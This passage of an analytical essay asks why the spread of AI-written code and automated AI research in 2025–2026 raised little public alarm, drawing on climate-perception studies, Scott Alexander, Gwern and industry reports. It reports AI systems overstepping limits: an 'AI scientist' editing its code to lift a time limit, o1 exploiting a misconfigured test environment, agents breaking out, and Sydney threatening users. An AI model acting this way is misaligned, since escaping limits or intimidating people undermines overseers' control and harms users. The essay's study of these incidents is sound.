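A baseline that moves with the change can hide it indefinitely. Suppose a town warms by half a degree every ten years, and its residents compare each year with the weather five years before. The difference they notice will be a quarter of a degree this year and still a quarter of a degree in 50 years, when the town is 2.5 degrees warmer. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimate of people's baseline to climate projections for a century of strong warming, about a quarter of the years were still cooler than people would have expected.

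But this baseline moves much too slowly to explain the lack of alarm about AI. Two to eight years before May 2026 is 2018 to 2024, and at the end of that period AI wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code. By that standard, 80% should have looked bizarre. In the formula above, *w* would be at least 24 months, and a *w* of four months is enough to trigger an alarm at 20 points.

People would have to get used to coding tools far faster than they get used to weather, and perhaps they do. The last week of March comes once a year, but a programmer may use a new model every day for a month and then take it for granted. Altman described something like this in 2025, when he wrote that people quickly go from amazement to asking for more. The impression is plausible, but the weather study provides no evidence for it.

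Moore and colleagues also measured people's moods, using tweets that didn't mention the weather. After five to ten years, people still used more negative language in extreme temperatures, even though they had long stopped remarking on them. People can stop talking about something that still bothers them, and this may be true of AI too. Most adults in the AP-NORC poll after Coxon's resignation thought AI was developing too fast, and they probably hadn't all formed this opinion that month.

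The weather study doesn't show that the loss of interest affects what people believe about climate change, as Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* points out. Those beliefs also depend on things like politics.

### Continuous charts and yes-or-no charts

The way a change is presented can make it look gradual or sudden. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, a paper by climate communication researchers, traces its idea to a lake in Princeton, New Jersey. The town had no dramatic floods or fires, but the lake had stopped freezing, and residents missed the skating.

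*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) showed people the history of a fictional town. Some saw a chart of its winter temperatures, and others saw whether its lake had frozen each winter. The two trends were equally strong. In experiments with 799 participants, people who saw yes-or-no data rated the impact of climate change 0.40 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in that group rated the impact higher than about 66% of the people who saw continuous data.

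*Informing the Boiling Frog* reports that people who saw the lake chart also thought the temperature had changed more, although their chart didn't show it. In a follow-up with 398 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to think the pattern had changed at a particular point, and they agreed more about when. The researchers call this an illusion, because the underlying trend was gradual.

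This experiment applies to AI better than the others do. A programmer who gives an agent a job sees something close to a yes-or-no result, like someone watching the lake, because the agent either finishes the job or doesn't. The public saw percentages and rising lines, which are more like thermometer readings. It was the programmers who reported a sudden change in late 2025, and they roughly agreed on the date.

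Some of the suddenness they remember may therefore be the same illusion, but some of it is probably real, because a steady fall in an agent's error rate can make a whole class of jobs worth handing over at about the same time. Similarly, the temperature at a lake may fall smoothly, but people can only skate once the ice is thick enough.

Companies can choose to present their progress as a series of stages, as Anthropic did with its own history in June. Its stages begin with staff typing code themselves, followed by chatbots, coding agents, and agents that delegate hours of work to other agents. The last stage, in which agents build and train models themselves, is dated "20XX?". The stages show readers that the work has changed in kind several times, which a single percentage doesn't. But the boundaries are blurry, and someone has to decide where to put them.

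People who see a jump also don't always act on it. The climate researchers measured how large people thought the change was, and left to future work whether yes-or-no charts lead people to act. Most programmers who noticed the jump in late 2025 changed how they worked but did not call for a response.

### Milestones that stop looking alarming

The blogger Scott Alexander has a related explanation that doesn't require the steps to be small. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, he argues that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it."

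He was writing in 2024 about two incidents. The Japanese start-up Sakana had built an "AI scientist" that ran computer experiments and wrote papers about them. When the system ran out of time, it edited its own code to remove the time limit. When OpenAI tested the hacking skills of its model o1, the testers accidentally made the target file inaccessible. The model got the file anyway through a badly configured part of the computer.

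Alexander thinks that in 2010 people would have called both incidents clear signs of danger, since Sakana's AI had removed a restriction on itself and OpenAI's had got around the limits of its test environment. By 2024 both had dull explanations. When Sakana's program ran out of time, its software sent the error message to a language model and asked for a fix. OpenAI had asked its model to hack into a file, and the model got around the limits to do so.

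The same thing had already happened with tests of intelligence. People once thought a machine would have to be intelligent to win at chess or to work out what a pronoun refers to in an ambiguous sentence. When machines did these things, people decided they were poor tests. Alexander gives three possible reasons: intelligence is easier to imitate than anyone expected, people are too proud to credit a machine with it, or it always looks mechanical once someone understands how it works. He accepts all three but leans toward the last.

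AI-written code fits this pattern quite well. Using an AI to help write its successor would once have sounded like the start of an intelligence explosion. By September 2026, the computer scientist John Thickstun could truthfully say that people had been doing it for years, which made it sound ordinary.

People are sometimes right to lose interest in a milestone, because they have learned that it was easier to reach than they thought or that less follows from it. An AI that writes 80% of a company's code while engineers direct it may well be less dangerous than someone who has never used one would assume from the number. But as Alexander admits, if every milestone looks harmless when it arrives, it's hard to say where to draw a line.

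Taken literally, though, his claim turned out to be wrong. He imagined a future in which AIs sometimes hacked their way out of the computers they ran on, and everyone left it to the cybersecurity people. But when OpenAI's agents did break out in July 2026, the incident alarmed the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The important difference from 2024 was probably that this time there were victims, whereas nobody could point to a victim of AI's rising share of merged code.

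Alexander's claim is more an alternative to the small-steps explanation than evidence for it. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov was a single event on a known date, yet people still talked themselves out of being impressed.

### Gradual progress as a source of warning

Many people who worry about AI expected gradual progress to make alarms more likely. They saw AI that improves AI as a faster, more concentrated version of using tools to make better tools, which people have done for thousands of years. They expected AI systems to become fairly good at improving themselves before becoming extremely good at it, so the earlier systems would cause smaller problems and people would learn from those before larger ones arose.

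Even with the warning, people might argue about what it meant, or agree that it was serious and still fail to stop.

Events in 2026 support both sides. There were plenty of warnings, including Anthropic's figures in June, the OpenAI incident in July and METR's assessment in November, and they came while people still directed the work, as the optimists had hoped. Some of the people closest to the technology responded by asking for ways to slow it down. But they did so late in the rise of AI-written code, and the laws they asked for do not exist yet.

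Gradual change gives people more time to prepare but makes it less obvious when to start. When the share rose evenly from 3% to 80%, the observer who had decided to sound the alarm at 50% had about five months before it reached 80%. If the share had jumped from 3% to 80% overnight, both observers would have sounded the alarm immediately, but with no time left to prepare. So slow progress helps people who have decided in advance what they will respond to, but it may do little for people who wait until something surprises them.

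### Fixing a level in advance

Anthropic had followed the first half of Quinn's advice. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a written threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and in November the company declared that it had met the threshold.

In one sense the level rule worked, because it did trigger. The estimates of the pace had crept up, so a rule that waited for a big jump would probably never have triggered.

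Anthropic's declaration on November 10 didn't work as a public alarm. It received little notice, and most of the people likely to care had already reacted to METR's assessment. AP had covered the assessment on November 5. The next day Cotra published an essay on it, warning in the subtitle that a simple extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz wrote on November 9 that METR's work had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner.

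The threshold is also hard to measure. Anyone can check whether a published share of code is above 50%, but METR needed eleven weeks inside the company to assess whether progress had doubled, and its range still ran from about 1.3 to 3. Although the rule contains an exact number, the sorites problem returns in the measurement. As evidence accumulates, the estimate may move from 1.7 to 1.9 to 2.1, with no particular day when it becomes clear that the true figure has passed 2.

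The declaration also rested on a forecast "rather than on what we have observed from current models", as the company said in a passage Zinner quotes. Outsiders therefore had no event to look at.

The threshold was also recent. In a 2025 revision of its policy, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for a dramatic acceleration. The version that applied in November 2026 had taken effect only in July. Companies should correct badly designed thresholds, but people outside Anthropic had four months to learn what the current one meant, and they had never practiced responding to it.

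The larger difference from Quinn's advice is what happens at the chosen level. The self-torturer is supposed to stop turning the dial, but Anthropic's policy called for closer monitoring, more security research and more reports, all of which the company can do while it keeps building better models. Reaching the threshold therefore caused no interruption that the public could see.

A cruder line might have worked better as an alarm. Suppose that in 2024 governments and AI companies had agreed to hold a public hearing once AI wrote half of the new code at any leading AI company. Google's figure would have triggered a hearing in the fall of 2025, and nobody would have needed confidential data to confirm it. The share of code is a poor measure of danger, so the hearing might have found little to worry about. A false alarm would be acceptable if it led only to a hearing, but not if it led to something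 as drastic as shutting down a company's research.

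## Other explanations for the missing alarm

Perhaps AI-written code was never alarming, or the important changes happened out of sight. Perhaps people saw the danger but had too much to lose by acting on it, or had never agreed on what should count as a warning sign. Each of these four explanations has supporters, and each makes at least one prediction that the small-steps explanation doesn't.

### Coding isn't research

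Some people think coding was never the bottleneck in AI research. If they're right, nobody missed anything, and the size of the steps makes no difference.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made a similar argument in September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research Claude was leading. He wrote that handing a task to AI is not the same as automating it, and that automating tasks doesn't necessarily speed up progress, let alone cause an intelligence explosion. He recalled that a year earlier, people had hoped or feared that software output would explode and engineers would become obsolete once AI could write nearly all the code. Many companies and teams have since reached that point. They ship software somewhat faster but still need engineers, and he thinks it's unclear whether users are better off.

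*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. They did it in about ten months. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90% of them. Some of the rise came from changes that affected everyone at the company. The paper's main estimate is that AI itself multiplied the number of pull requests by about 1.5.

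The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to hit the target. The company also didn't have to undo a larger share of pull requests. But the researchers could not measure what the extra code accomplished. The extra code also left each reviewer with about twice as many pull requests. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

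*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how much of the extra code turned into finished software. It uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, and compares each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the paper's estimates for developers who adopted code completion and both kinds of agent, those that work alongside a programmer and those that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a finished version that people can install.

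| What the researchers counted | Output compared with before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide when a product is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimated how easily AI's output can replace human effort at each stage, and got an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which is low. Take a single stage that gives equal weight to the work arriving from the stage before, *X*, and the human effort at this stage, *H*. Its output is

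(½ × *X*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If *X* and *H* both start at 1, doubling *X* raises the output to 1.21, and an unlimited supply of *X* raises it only to 1.26. The output can grow further if people move the time they save on coding to this stage, which raises *H*.

Users noticed even less. New apps became more common in most of the four marketplaces that the researchers studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four.

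These results are good evidence that a large increase in code can lead to only a small increase in software. They are weaker evidence about AI research, because the GitHub study leaves out software that companies keep for their own use, including the code that trains models. The study counts releases, so its results wouldn't reflect a training run that finished a week sooner.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps improve itself, but estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a much simpler model than his, a ten-point improvement in AI speeds up research enough to add a fraction *f* of that gain, which then adds a fraction *f* of the new gain, and so on, for a total of 10 / (1 − *f*) points. At *f* = 1, the gains never run out. With feedback five to ten times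 weaker, *f* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the ten points become about 11 to 12.5.

Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published the essay, lists Naam's reasons in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Naam argued that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that each further gain in ability would speed up research by less, and that keeping up the pace would take exponentially more money and computing power. He also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating.

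In November, Naam added data on how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that AI completes there 80% of the time with estimates extrapolated from METR's time horizons. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. At OpenAI, a model estimated to handle ten-hour tasks would handle tasks of only about 18 minutes.

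Naam's data is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on benchmarks, but he was probably wrong about acceleration. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves to past results on four measures of ability and checked which best predicted results it had held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, so the result didn't show that AI was speeding up research. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, is more direct evidence of such a speedup.

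Anthropic also disputes how much research depends on brilliant ideas. In its June report, it wrote that field-changing ideas arrive years apart. In between, people mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this kind of work.

If coding was the wrong thing to worry about, informed people would have stayed calm even if AI had taken it over in a day, and would have become alarmed only when research sped up. The evidence fits both predictions fairly well. Many programmers noticed a jump in late 2025 and raised no alarm about self-improvement, and the people who called for a slowdown in 2026 were worried about automated research.

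But this explanation gives people little reason to stay calm once research has sped up. Feedback that doesn't sustain itself can still be dangerous, because doubling the pace of research halves the time people have to find and fix problems. Narayanan does think that people could lose control if AI ran the whole process of self-improvement without them, and that regulators should focus on that.

The company study also offers a rough test of whether the change came in steps. Three major models came out during the study, and the researchers looked for a jump in output after each one. They ran the same test for August 2025, when no model came out, and found an effect as large as those of the real releases. Developers took up each model over several months, so even a sharp improvement would have reached the company gradually. In the much larger GitHub sample, however, the gains did follow the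 timing of major releases.

### The important changes happened in private

Outsiders can't react to something they don't know about. In October 2026, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a report that offered "a rare look" at how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to build self-improving AI while warning about its dangers. By then, AI had been writing most of Anthropic's code for about a year.

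AI companies use their best models before anyone else can. In March 2026 Anthropic was asking its researchers how much Mythos Preview helped them, a month before it announced the model. Outsiders who judged AI by the products on sale were therefore judging older models.

Companies also decide what evidence to share. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR reviewed the argument in May using unpublished material from Anthropic and concluded that the report didn't adequately support it. Naam called it "irresponsible" of Anthropic to make METR remove its most compelling evidence from the November assessment when the company was saying that AI would soon double its pace of progress. He thinks OpenAI has set a better example by publishing data on its own work.

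If small steps dull people's reactions, employees of AI companies should have been among the calmest. But they also had the private data, so they should have been among the most worried if secrecy was keeping outsiders calm. Many were worried. Lambert (2026) writes in *Where I stand on RSI* that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were already very anxious about the risks and pace of AI a year earlier, and especially once agents became more useful at the start of 2026.

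This isn't a clean test, though, because the employees might have been more anxious than the public even without any private data. Lambert, an AI researcher who considers himself a moderate, thinks the competitive culture around these companies amplifies any concern about AI. People who fear AI may also be more likely to join a company that talks about safety.

If secrecy was the main reason people weren't alarmed, they should have become alarmed when the companies disclosed more. That mostly didn't happen in June. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, who saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's report. In September, *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reported that two leading labs had disclosed in the same week that AI was increasingly helping to build its next version. By then the heads of the labs had already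 called for a slowdown, so it's hard to tell what the disclosures added.

Some attentive outsiders did take METR's findings seriously. A week after METR's assessment, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI as good as the best human researchers was at most a couple of years away. Earlier in the year he had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. He cited METR's finding as evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research, but he had been changing his mind for three months, partly because of AI's progress in math.

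Secrecy explains fairly well why outsiders learned late that research had sped up. It doesn't explain why they reacted so little to the share of code AI was writing, since Google had been announcing its figure since 2024.

### Acting on it was costly

People can also see a danger clearly and do nothing because the downsides of acting are too great. Anthropic reasoned partly along these lines in June. It wrote that a slowdown would probably be good if it gave the world more time to deal with AI's consequences, but could make everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. A single lab could pause immediately, but the company thought this "accomplishes much less", because it would change which lab was in front without starting the wider discussion the world needs.

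Suppose a lab is three months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for a year. The rival catches up after three months and leads for the other nine, so the year-long pause delays the most advanced AI in the world by only three months. The delay would be longer if the rival had been relying on copying the leader, or if it also chose to slow down.

A joint pause would achieve more but is much harder to arrange. Anthropic wrote that several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and the chips it needs have many other uses. The labs would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Countries have reached such agreements on some weapons, but building the inspections and trust took decades.

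Mowshowitz thinks the labs do have a choice. In November he wrote that they "could choose to stop", and that governments or the public could also stop them. After reading Anthropic's stock-market filing, he concluded that the company would admit outside evaluators even if other labs didn't, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also thought the company was playing down how much it would sacrifice for safety.

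Anthropic's finances support both sides of this argument. According to Mowshowitz, it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it could probably survive a pause. But it has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, which would be hard to pay for if it stopped growing.

Anthropic was probably too pessimistic about what one lab could achieve. Coxon acted alone, and his resignation, which cost him money, did more to start a public discussion than the company's June report. A leading lab that stopped for a year would give up far more than he did, and its pause would be much harder to dismiss as marketing. The pause might still fail to persuade rival labs, and the delays of 2026 were too short to show whether it would.

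The companies also want much of what a pause would prevent. According to a post in the introduction to Naam's September essay, Noam Brown of OpenAI described AI that can do AI research as the company's top priority, ahead of models that sell. But OpenAI says, in a statement Narayanan quotes, that nobody should pursue the full form of recursive self-improvement until they can do so safely.

If the main obstacle was what people stood to lose, they should have spoken up when they risked little and acted when others would act with them. The small-steps explanation predicts neither. On September 12, the heads of rival labs backed Amodei's call within hours, which fits the first explanation well. AI hadn't changed in those hours, but each of them could now support a slowdown without being the only one.

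What people stood to lose is a less convincing explanation for their silence before June, because calling something alarming means giving up much less than stopping work on it. But employees who speak up may damage their careers or look foolish, and how foolish they look depends on what everyone around them is doing.

### Nobody had agreed on a signal

In Latané and Darley's smoke experiment, published in 1968, 18 of the 24 students who sat alone (75%) reported the smoke. If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report it, regardless of what the others did, somebody would have reported it in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Somebody reported it in only 38%.

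The students who stayed quiet said afterward that they had decided there wasn't a fire. Some thought the smoke was steam or vapor from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. So seeing others stay calm probably affected what the students believed, as well as whether they spoke.

People who work on AI, by contrast, argue about its dangers constantly, but they don't agree on what they are looking for. In July, METR (2026) surveyed how people used the term "recursive self-improvement". Karpathy, Patel and Musk had used it for any feedback in which better AI leads to faster improvement. Lambert reserved it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's June report, meant AI that improves without people.

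Recursive self-improvement began years ago by the loosest of these definitions and hasn't started by the strictest. An announcement that it has begun will therefore seem obvious to some listeners and wrong to others. METR decided not to use the term in a technical sense and instead asked how strong the feedback was.

The writer Gwern doubts that any event could settle the argument by itself. People often say they will worry once there has been a "warning shot", an incident that reveals a danger without doing serious harm. Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because the incident did no serious harm, people can always call it a minor bug.

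Gwern's example is Sydney, a personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Sydney threatened to kill users or report them to the police, but people found the threats funny because everyone knew it could do neither. Microsoft patched the behavior without fixing its causes, and Sydney became the subject of songs and memes. Gwern expects most early warnings to look similarly harmless, because an AI that fails to do damage tends to look incompetent.

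Industrial accidents often develop through normalization of deviance. A fault causes no harm, so people conclude that it is safe and carry on, and the next fault worries them less. When a steel plant blows up, investigators find many warnings that people had explained away. Normalization of deviance resembles the small-steps explanation, except that people relax because nothing bad has happened rather than because each step was small.

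People may relax too much after an early stage passes safely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that automating AI research will end in disaster. They also think that, even if disaster is coming, there is a 99% chance that nothing goes badly wrong while AI is only writing code under supervision. If that stage passes safely, their estimate should fall only from 20% to about 19.8%, because they expected the stage to be safe either way.

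On Gwern's account, even a large step would not alarm people if it did no harm. That is roughly what happened after the jump that programmers noticed in late 2025. But the OpenAI incident in July 2026 counts against both Alexander's claim and Gwern's stronger claim that there will be no warning shots at all.

In her 2021 essay *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace argued that people often act on a danger without an alarm. In 1974, for example, a group of prominent biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain gene-splicing experiments, although no accident had prompted the request. Most complied, and the next year biologists met in California to agree on safety rules.

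Grace's point also holds for AI. More than a thousand employees signed the July letter without an agreed threshold for doing so. The lack of a signal can therefore explain a delay but not permanent inaction. The biologists also had an easier job, because their field was small and waiting a few months did not mean losing a market worth billions of dollars.

### Insiders, programmers and the public

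Most of these explanations can be true together. The main exception is that nobody can at once think that nothing alarming has happened and hold back because they would lose too much by acting. But the two explanations can apply to different people, or to one person at different times. An AI researcher, for example, might move from the first to the second after seeing new data on how fast the field is moving.

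Secrecy makes it more reasonable to think that nothing alarming has happened. An outsider who looked carefully at the public evidence in the spring of 2026 would have found far more code, slightly more finished software and little sign of faster research. Secrecy also makes it harder to agree on a signal, because people can't base one on figures they haven't seen. Without an agreed signal, acting is riskier, since a lab that slows down can't count on the others doing the same.

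For insiders at the AI companies, the best explanation is that they had something to lose by raising an alarm. They had the data, and many were anxious well before the public was, but their companies were in a race that no company could stop alone. They had also heard false alarms before. Lambert recalls loud debates about AI safety in 2023 and 2024, and says the main risks people warned about then did not arrive on schedule. Someone who remembered those debates might well have waited for better evidence before speaking up again.

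Programmers elsewhere had more reason to think that coding isn't research. They used AI every day, so they knew it still needed people to direct it and check its work, and most of them weren't building AI. Some also had little choice about using it. Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation for every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools, according to He and colleagues. A programmer who refused on principle could have lost their job without slowing AI down.

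Secrecy and the lack of an agreed signal best explain the public's lack of alarm. Most people had no access to the unreleased models or the private data, and news reports used one phrase for several different things. People also saw little change in their own lives, and Demirer and colleagues found that new apps weren't getting more use. Anthropic expects daily life to change little for a while even if AI starts to build its own successors, because drug trials, elections and much else will still take as long as they do now.
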